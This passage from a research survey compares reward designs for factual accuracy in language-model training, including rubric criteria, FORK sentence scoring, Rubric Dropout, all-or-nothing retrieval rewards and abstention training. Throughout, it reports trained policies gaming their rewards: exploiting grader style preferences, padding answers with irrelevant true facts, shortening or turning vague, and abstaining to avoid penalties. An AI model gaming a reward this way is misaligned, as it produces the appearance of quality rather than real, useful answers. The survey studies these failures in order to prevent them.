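| OnlineRubrics | 26.8% | 38.7% | 4.05 | 8,736 |
| FORK | 53.2% | 32.5% | 4.81 | 3,533 |

Standard training had lowered precision by 21.1 points, and the general criteria recovered only 2.1 of them. Factual correctness did not improve. Answers met the absence-based criteria already in the rubrics 34.0% of the time, compared with 37.2% after standard training and 40.4% before training.

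One likely reason is that a single criterion has little effect on the total reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found an average of about 30 criteria per rubric in the same medical collection. In a rubric of that length, an added criterion of average weight would determine about 3% of the reward, and a policy could make up for failing it by meeting one more criterion that asks for content.

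The criterion also gives one mark to the whole answer, so removing only some of the false statements earns nothing. With answers of more than 8,000 characters, a strict grader might fail all 16 in a group, or a lenient one might pass them all, and either result would leave GRPO without a signal. Ryu and colleagues do not report how often the marks differed within a group, so we cannot tell from their results which of these problems mattered most.

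In the reweighting test, the model set the new weights after reading each answer, and it was instructed to consider how much damage that answer's faults did. Two answers to the same question could therefore receive different weights for the same criterion, which makes their rewards harder to compare. For this reason, the result is weak evidence against a heavier penalty that a developer fixes in advance.

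The general criteria worked better on science questions. Precision was 41.8% before training, 33.5% after standard training and 37.9% after training with the general criteria, so the criteria recovered about half of the loss. The science answers were about half as long as the medical ones, which may have made it easier for a whole answer to pass. But precision here also combines truth with necessity, and the researchers don't report factual correctness for science separately.

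### Scoring every sentence

FORK replaces the single mark with a verdict on each sentence. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of roughly one sentence, leaving out headings, greetings and other text without content.
2. The grader finds the sentences that helped meet each rubric criterion. Every criterion that the answer meets has one unit of credit, which those sentences share equally. If two sentences both give the landing date, each gets half a credit for it.
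3. The grader looks at the credits and sets a threshold for the answer. A sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches the threshold, although the grader's instructions also tell it to remove sentences that repeat an earlier one.
4. Separately, the grader decides whether each sentence is factually correct. One error makes the whole sentence incorrect.
5. A formula combines the verdicts with the answer's coverage.

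For an answer with $n$ sentences, let $N_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is necessary and $C_i$ be 1 if it is correct, and let both be 0 otherwise. Precision $P$ and the reward $R$ are

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i,\qquad R=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,V}{\beta^2P+V}$$

where $V$ is the answer's coverage. If both $P$ and $V$ are zero, so is the reward. Values of $\beta$ above 1 give more weight to coverage. With $\beta$ at 1, the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays low if either of them is low.

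The Apollo rubric's three positive criteria show how this works. Suppose that an answer has one sentence each for the landing date, the crew and the lunar samples, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The table shows the reward for this answer and five variations, with $\beta$ at 1:

| Answer | Precision | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds Collins's invented telephone call | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
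| Adds the true story of the school assembly | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adds a wrong launch date to the crew sentence | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Dates the landing to 24 July | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Leaves out the sentence with the landing date | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

FORK penalises the wrong landing date more than a missing one. It also penalises the wrong launch date, although the rubric never mentions the launch. But it penalises the invented call and the true school assembly equally, because neither helps to meet a criterion. Whether a sentence is true affects the reward only if the sentence has already passed the test for necessity.

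On the medical questions, FORK raised precision to 53.2%, from the original model's 46.6%, and kept most of the gain in coverage. Setting $\beta$ to 1.25 gave 49.0% precision and 35.8% coverage, which matches the coverage of standard training. Replacing the harmonic mean of precision and coverage with a simple average raised precision to 55.3% but cut coverage to 26.2%, because the policy could make up for missing content with a few safe sentences.

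In another version, the grader judged whether each sentence was correct and whether it was necessary, instead of using the credit system. The general criteria ask almost the same two questions about the whole answer. Asking them about each sentence and combining the result with coverage gave a precision of 47.7%, compared with 27.6% for the general criteria. This comparison slightly favours the sentence-by-sentence version, because GPT-5.4 used the same prompt to measure precision in the final test. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the general criteria failed mainly because of how the reward used them.

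Ryu and colleagues also used FORK's formula with criteria that a model wrote for each new answer during training. Precision reached only 39.3%. The model's instructions covered padding, repetition and digression, and excluded criteria about the point a sentence makes. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether new criteria against specific falsehoods would help.

### How much of the improvement is truth?

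FORK's factual correctness score was 4.81, slightly below the original model's 4.90. FORK avoided nearly all of the decline that standard training caused, but the gain in precision doesn't show that the policy became more truthful than the original model.

Even the size of that decline is hard to interpret, because the scale counts errors per answer. Taken literally, the scores mean that the original model made one or two errors per answer, and that after standard training it made two or three in answers nearly four times as long. Much of the extra text was repetition. In one example, the model ended its answer with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then answered the question again, and kept repeating this. Removing the repeated answers would greatly improve precision without correcting any errors.

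Removing unnecessary text can also remove falsehoods. In a physics example, the model trained on the standard rubric correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then added a check in which it wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero, and tried to explain away the contradiction. The FORK model stopped after the calculation. Rewarding necessity alone might have had the same effect. Ryu and colleagues did not train a version with only one of the two tests, so how much the truth test contributed is unknown.

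That test also relies on the grader's memory. The prompt offers the verdicts "correct", "incorrect" and "uncertain", and a fourth for sentences that assert nothing checkable. "Uncertain" is only for claims that the grader cannot confirm from memory, and the prompt does not mention search. The grader should mark Collins's telephone call uncertain, but it should also mark many obscure true claims that way. Since $C_i$ is 1 only for a correct sentence, an uncertain one presumably gets 0. That would apply the support standard with the grader's memory as the only evidence.

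The preference results need similar caution, because a single preference rate can depend as much on the graders' prompt as on the answers. Graders without a rubric preferred the FORK model to the original on 68.0% of the medical questions, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on the standard rubric. FORK also did well with a different prompt, at 84.8%, but the same change raised the figure for the version with newly written criteria from 14.3% to 65.2%.

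### What could make ordinary factual criteria work

A simple criterion against false statements may still work, because Ryu and colleagues tried only one wording with one grader, and that grader's verdicts on truth agreed only partly with those of stronger models. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the training grader cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. So a better grader helps considerably even with the same rubric, and a factual criterion should benefit more than most because it depends so heavily on the grader's ability to detect errors.

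Baichuan's developers moved the factual check out of the rubric and into an evidence checker that runs alongside it and searches medical sources for each claim. To save time, the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same meaning, which reduces the number of searches by about 85%. But it can wrongly match claims that differ only in a dose, and the same could happen with dates. If the system had stored "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969" as true, it could then accept an answer that gives 24 July. The developers use a separate denoising step to deal with such errors.

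New criteria can also be written during training. OnlineRubrics raised factual correctness from 3.77 to 4.05, recovering about a quarter of the loss from standard training. Ryu and colleagues did not test Shao and colleagues' search-based method, which might be better at identifying falsehoods. *MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria in response to the policy's answers, and it checks that each answer contains the information the grader credits. Such systems don't necessarily target factual accuracy. *AMARIS* (2026) looks for flaws in the rubric during training, and its instructions give the example of a new criterion that deducts a point for answers longer than three paragraphs.

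A developer could also prevent an answer from offsetting a false statement with points from other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named fault, which the paper calls a failure clause. For a question about Apollo 11, one group could cover the moonwalk, and an answer that described a second moonwalk would earn none of that group's points.

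Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases to test how the reward would change. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised the ordinary reward by 0.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 5.8. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model with each reward and measured how appropriate its answers were, using physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The score was 54.1 before training, 26.0 with the ordinary rubric and 36.8 with the groups. Without the failure clauses it was 34.5, a small difference compared with the variation between training runs. Appropriateness is also different from factual accuracy, since one of the criteria, for instance, asks whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in the text.

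Rubric Dropout, published in August 2026, takes a different approach. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed rubric lets a policy find a cheap way to meet a criterion and then use it at every step. At each training step, their method therefore leaves out a random part of the rubric. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that the method drops, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

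where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight and $g_k$ the grader's mark. All the answers in a group face the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. On average, dropout does not change which answers the training favours. It makes the signal noisier when an answer's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, and less so when the answer is better in many respects. Yang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results, not as an established mechanism.

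GPT-4o-mini graded the policy during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, checked it every 20 steps. The test questions and rubrics came from other collections. Without dropout, an eight-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table shows averages for steps 400 to 600. Wrong credits are the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met and Claude did not.

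| Criteria dropped | Medicine: Claude's score | Medicine: wrong credits | Science: Claude's score | Science: wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak at the higher dropout rate, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, the peak scores were almost the same with and without dropout. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a lower medical score than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differ most also gave a lower medical score than dropping none, perhaps because these are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

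Similar criteria can undermine dropout. If two criteria both require the landing date and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and dropping each group as a whole. This raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and model size. Most of these comparisons use one training run per setting.

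None of these runs tested an added factual criterion. Claude's scores also came from rubrics, so they could miss any falsehood the rubrics did not cover. Dropout could weaken a general prohibition on invented events, because at a 50% rate such inventions would go unpenalised in half the training steps. Yang and colleagues mention exempting criteria that should never be dropped, but did not try it. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, exempting the prohibition and dropping half the others would raise the prohibition's share of the reward from about 3% to more than 6%.

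## When penalties teach a model to say less

In a rubric of 30 criteria, a single factual criterion carries too little weight to change much. A developer can instead make factual accuracy most or all of the reward, but the model can then most easily reduce its false statements by saying less overall. A policy trained this way might drop only Collins's invented telephone call from its account of Apollo 11, or it might also drop true details such as the crew and the lunar samples. Experiments have produced partly conflicting results on which of these happens.

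### Precision as the whole reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their reward, which combines factual precision, detail (weighted by $\lambda$) and preference over a reference answer (weighted by $\mu$). They warn that rewarding precision alone shortens answers, and that rewarding detail as well encourages irrelevant facts, as in the Leon Wildes answer.

They then compared versions of the reward on six benchmarks. The table shows average results per answer, with $\mu$ set to 0.1 wherever the reward includes preference. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

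| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
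| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the paper's main result, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points, while the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. This result comes from the version with precision and preference, which has no bonus for detail, so the extra detail appeared without any direct reward for it.

The table also conflicts with the paper's warning about rewarding precision alone. That reward cut the total number of claims from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. This may be partly because the model had already lost detail before reinforcement learning and could regain it. The researchers had first trained it to imitate the most precise of its own answers, which lowered its supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

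In this experiment, adding a small bonus for detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but it made the answers less relevant. GPT-4o preferred them only 36.9% of the time. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. An answer about Apollo 11, for example, might include facts about rockets or the Moon's geology.

### Paying for the content that a question requires

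A preference bonus rewards better answers without specifying what they should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to specify this in *From Refuse to Richness*. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each listed the key points for a question, and gpt-oss-120b merged the lists into at most 25 points, some required and some optional. An answer's coverage $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points it contains. Once it contains them all, optional points can add at most 0.2.

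The factual part of the reward, $G$, is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. When the policy has a document to work from, the grader must count any factual sentence without a clear supporting excerpt as unsupported. For questions without a document, the grader may use its own knowledge.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained on its R1 model's outputs. They used 4,000 questions, half of which came with a document, and compared five rewards. In the table, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $q$ is 1 if a grader prefers the answer over the original model's and 0 otherwise. "Grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "sentences" is the average number of factual sentences.

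| Reward | Qwen: grounded | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: sentences | DeepSeek: grounded | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| $G$ | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| $G+0.1\log(1+F)+0.1q$ | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| $0.5G+0.5C$ | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
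| $0.5G+0.4C+0.1q$ | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| $C$ | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Rewarding only grounding nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers from Qwen3-4B but lowered coverage. Rewarding only coverage had the opposite effect, as ordinary rubrics did in the medical experiments.

The researchers favour the blended reward

$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,q$$

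which improved both grounding and coverage for both models. Only this reward and the one for coverage alone beat both original models on two tests of other abilities, and coverage alone did so at the expense of grounding. One test was creative writing, measured by how often a model's text beat a fixed rival's. The blended reward raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 20.8% to 29.2%, while grounding alone cut it to 10.8%. The other was CL-bench, which grades answers based on supplied material against checklists. Here Qwen3-4B's score rose from 12.6% to 13.6% with the blend and fell to 9.0% with grounding alone.

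The blend is still a weak remedy for false statements, since nearly three-quarters of Qwen3-4B's answers contained an unsupported sentence after training. The formula suggests why. If a rubric has ten required points, covering one more adds 0.032 to the reward, while the first unsupported sentence lowers it by 0.5. Adding a sentence that covers another point to a fully grounded answer therefore raises the expected reward only if that sentence is more than about 94% likely to be supported. After the first unsupported sentence, further ones don't reduce the reward. Almost four in five of the original model's test answers contained at least one, so for many answers the reward may have mainly rewarded coverage.

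The coverage figures for Qwen3-4B also need caution. They average four benchmarks, including one where the model writes biographies from memory. On that benchmark, coverage was 0.39 for the original model and below 0.05 after training with every reward, including the one for coverage alone. Five such different rewards are unlikely to have caused the same collapse, so the researchers may have measured the original model differently. Without this benchmark, the coverage loss from rewarding only grounding shrinks from 0.125 to about 0.05. Most of the remaining loss comes from questions with a supplied document, where the number of factual sentences fell by half. The DeepSeek model lost coverage on all four benchmarks, which is better evidence that a strict penalty removes useful content.

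### All-or-nothing and graded rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues also cancelled the whole reward for a single error, but they reported little loss of useful content. They compared their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward with a graded reward, the share of claims that VeriScore marks as supported. The table shows the share of unsupported claims in long answers, averaged over biographies and a set of questions about other real people, places and things. In AlpacaEval, a grader compares open-ended answers. The general average covers ten benchmarks, including AlpacaEval.

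| Model and reward | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, graded | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.2% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, graded | 46.9% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing | 37.7% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward did better on every measure. A third reward, a general quality rating from a language model, raised Qwen3-8B's share of unsupported claims to 65.4%.

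The comparison with the graded reward was slightly uneven. Training with the all-or-nothing reward typically ran for 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the graded runs at 1,000 because the model's other abilities were getting worse. They also describe the graded reward as VeriScore alone, without a bonus for relevance. In the Meta experiment, rewarding precision alone also made the grader less likely to prefer the model's answers, and adding a small preference bonus reversed this. The fall on AlpacaEval is therefore consistent with Meta's results, but it is little evidence about a graded reward that includes such a bonus.

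Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three intermediate designs:

- **A pass mark for VeriScore.** An answer received 1 if at least half of its claims had support. The reward remained sensitive to writing style, and general quality fell.
- **The share of claims without a contradiction.** The policy learned to write true statements that were less relevant, which lowered its AlpacaEval score.
- **A rating from 0 to 10 by the same grader.** The policy exploited the grader's preference for certain styles.

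Therefore, neither a reward of 0 or 1 nor a contradiction standard was enough to prevent the damage. The researchers think the combination of judging the answer as a whole and allowing no partial credit prevented it.

Later tests found much less difference between the two kinds of reward. *Only Say What You Know* retrained five models with both, this time including detail and preference in the graded reward. The two versions of each model never differed in precision by more than 2.4 percentage points, and neither reward raised any model's precision by more than that. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported that unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the retraining, precision on biographies was 30.7% before training with the all-or-nothing reward and 29.6% after. These runs were baselines for a competing method, so they may have been tuned less carefully,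 and they used different training questions. Either could explain part of the gap, but the original gains depend on more than the reward formula.

*From Refuse to Richness* follows an earlier experiment by the same group that supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a reward of 0 or 1 with a reward equal to the share of supported claims, keeping the rest of the training the same. The graded reward made individual claims slightly more accurate but had little or no advantage in the share of flawless answers.

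### What could explain the disagreement

The evidence standard is one possible explanation for why some penalties teach a model to say less. Under a support standard, the true but obscure story about the school assembly can cancel the reward as easily as the invented telephone call, so training pushes the policy more towards leaving things out. This explanation fits the contrast between *From Refuse to Richness* and the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, but not the Meta experiment, which used a support standard and ended with more supported claims. The standard may matter most when a single failure cancels the whole reward.

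The evidence is more direct for the penalty on drift from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues varied its strength, the policy exploited the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers at a coefficient of 0.001, but its answers kept their content at 0.003. The best value seems to depend on the model, since they used 0.001 for their main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B.

Wang and colleagues removed the drift penalty in 2025, and the number of claims fell sharply. *From Refuse to Richness* lists no drift penalty among its settings, and its learning rate was three times that of Chen, Asai and colleagues, so its policies could move further with each update. When the researchers first rewarded the DeepSeek model for grounding alone, its answers got shorter within a few steps. They added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, which prevents the most extreme shortening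 but does not require a full answer.

Early stopping explains less, because it mainly cut short the graded runs. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a run once its score on any general benchmark had dropped by 10%. This may still make the final table look somewhat better, because they used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop and to measure the result.

The choice of test questions probably explains a lot. The next table shows the average number of claims per answer before and after training with all-or-nothing rewards. The figures for Qwen3-4B and MiMo follow from the claim counts and accuracies that Wang and colleagues reported in 2025.

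| Model | Questions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | Biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (Wang and colleagues) | Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| MiMo (Wang and colleagues) | Biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (Wang and colleagues) | LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo (Wang and colleagues) | LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

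Most of the original claims in biographies were unsupported, so a policy could cut many claims and lose little of value. On LongFact, about nine in ten of Qwen3-4B's original claims were correct, and the same training removed roughly three supported claims for every unsupported one.

Chen, Asai and colleagues gave claim counts only for biographies, where cutting claims does the least harm, so their finding that the policy kept nearly all its correct claims may not hold for subjects the model knows well, such as Apollo 11. Penalties don't always reduce the number of correct claims, though. On LongFact, Meta's model kept about 37 supported claims per answer while its precision rose from 60.0% to 79.4%. It started with more errors to remove than Qwen3-4B did, and its reward was graded, so one mistake did not cancel all of it.

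### When abstention is useful

Abstention is useful if it replaces many wrong answers and few right ones. This is easiest to measure on short questions. The table shows how Qwen3-8B answered before and after training with the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. Both times, the model was prompted to say "I don't know" when unsure. PopQA consists of short factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. The figures for right answers and for abstentions before training are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

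| Outcome | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| "I don't know" | 8% | 55% | 1% | 28% |

After training, the model gave about two fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per hundred PopQA questions. It had not forgotten the answers it withheld, since its accuracy when required to guess was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

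This result depends on the penalty for drifting from the original model as well as on the reward. Admitting ignorance earns 1, the same as a right answer, so a policy that always abstained would get the maximum reward. The drift penalty discourages the policy from abandoning answers that the original model would usually get right.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues gave abstention a smaller reward. A right answer to a short question scored 1 point, an abstention 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeded 10%. Before training, Qwen3-4B attempted 73% of the questions in SimpleQA and got about 4% of those attempts right. After training, it attempted 15% and got about 12% of those attempts right. Abstaining this often suits a model that knows so few of the answers.

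The model also learned to abstain quickly. In MiMo's training on trivia questions, wrong answers fell steeply over the first 40 steps, while accuracy barely changed and rose clearly only later. A developer who stopped training early would get most of the added caution but little of the gain in accuracy.

But the habit can depend on the prompt. In another test, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend including the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

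Refusing outright is usually too blunt for long answers, and how good it looks depends on how the test scores it. Wang and colleagues counted an answer without any claims as fully correct. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography questions, and its share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%. Refusals could account for most of that gain. *Only Say What You Know* gives no credit to an answer without supported claims, and under that scoring, training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its combined score for precision and detail from 65.6 to 30.2. Someone who asks about Apollo 11 would be better served by an answer that describes the landing and marks the launch date as uncertain.

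### Evasion and vagueness

An evasive policy leaves out facts it could state correctly, because leaving them out carries less risk of a penalty. In 2025, Wang and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this, each in addition to the reward for a flawless answer.

The first penalised brevity only slightly, deducting 0.2 points from an answer with no extra detail, 0.1 from one with some and nothing from a rich one. A bare answer with no errors earns 0.8, while a rich one earns 1 if it has no errors and 0 otherwise. The rich answer is therefore the better choice only if it has more than an 80% chance of being free of errors, which is hard to achieve with 20 claims.

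The second gave a bonus when a grader found the answer more informative than the original model's, but it did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the original answers contained so many false details that the grader preferred the shorter answers anyway.

The third rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This produced more claims late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the three on every benchmark. The ratio did not distinguish true claims from false ones, or central facts from trivial ones. A rubric of required points is better at separating central facts from trivial ones, because it gives credit for naming the Apollo 11 crew but not for adding a fact about the weather.

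Vagueness is harder to detect, because a vague answer can contain as many claims as a precise one. "Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969", "Apollo 11 landed in July 1969" and "Apollo 11 landed in the 1960s" are all true, and a checker that counts supported claims gives them equal credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the model trained on VeriScore tended to write broad, superficial statements where the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward gave details. They show sample answers but do not measure how often this happened. Their own reward could encourage the same habit, since its grading prompt accepts incomplete information as correct. Factual rewards could plausibly make answers vaguer, but there is little direct evidence of how much, as neither the Meta experiment nor *From Refuse to Richness* measured how specific the claims were.

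A less specific statement can also be the most honest one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes that a model replace an uncertain claim with a broader one it is confident in, instead of dropping the claim. The idea extends earlier work on image classifiers that answer "dog" when they can't be sure of "golden retriever". A model that knows the month of the Moon landing but not the day should write "July 1969", though the same answer is evasive if the model knows the day.

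A rubric can encourage honest but less specific answers by giving them partial credit. Suppose that the Apollo rubric gave 5 points for the full date, 2 for the month and year alone, and −3 for a date with the wrong day. A policy that always got the month and year right would then raise its expected score by naming the day only if its chance of being right exceeded 5/8. If it was certain to get the day right, it would score 3 points less by leaving the day out. Without the partial credit, naming the day would raise its expected score whenever that chance exceeded 3/8, so the policy would guess more often.

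*Only Say What You Know*, published in May 2026, teaches this kind of selection by example, without reinforcement learning. Its method, calibration-aware generation, has three main steps:

1. A model reasons about a question and writes an answer. VeriScore then checks each step of the reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable.
2. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps. It softens or removes the rest and adds nothing new.
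3. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer itself, so it needs no search afterwards.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. After training, Qwen3-14B's own precision rose from 62.7% to 72.5% across five benchmarks, while its recall, which measures detail, fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. Qwen3-8B's precision rose by 10.6 points, but its recall fell by 6.4 points.

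The labels appear to control what the model leaves out. When the researchers randomly changed reliable labels to unreliable ones, the answers became shorter, and the opposite change made them longer. This is better evidence of selection than shorter answers alone, because a policy that had only learned to be brief would not respond to the labels.

But the recall figure may hide some lost content. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, and recall stops rising once an answer reaches the number of supported claims expected for its subject. If that number is 20, an answer that drops from 40 supported claims to 20 loses no recall. Recall also counts a vaguer claim the same as an exact one, so replacing "20 July 1969" with "the late 1960s" would not lower it.
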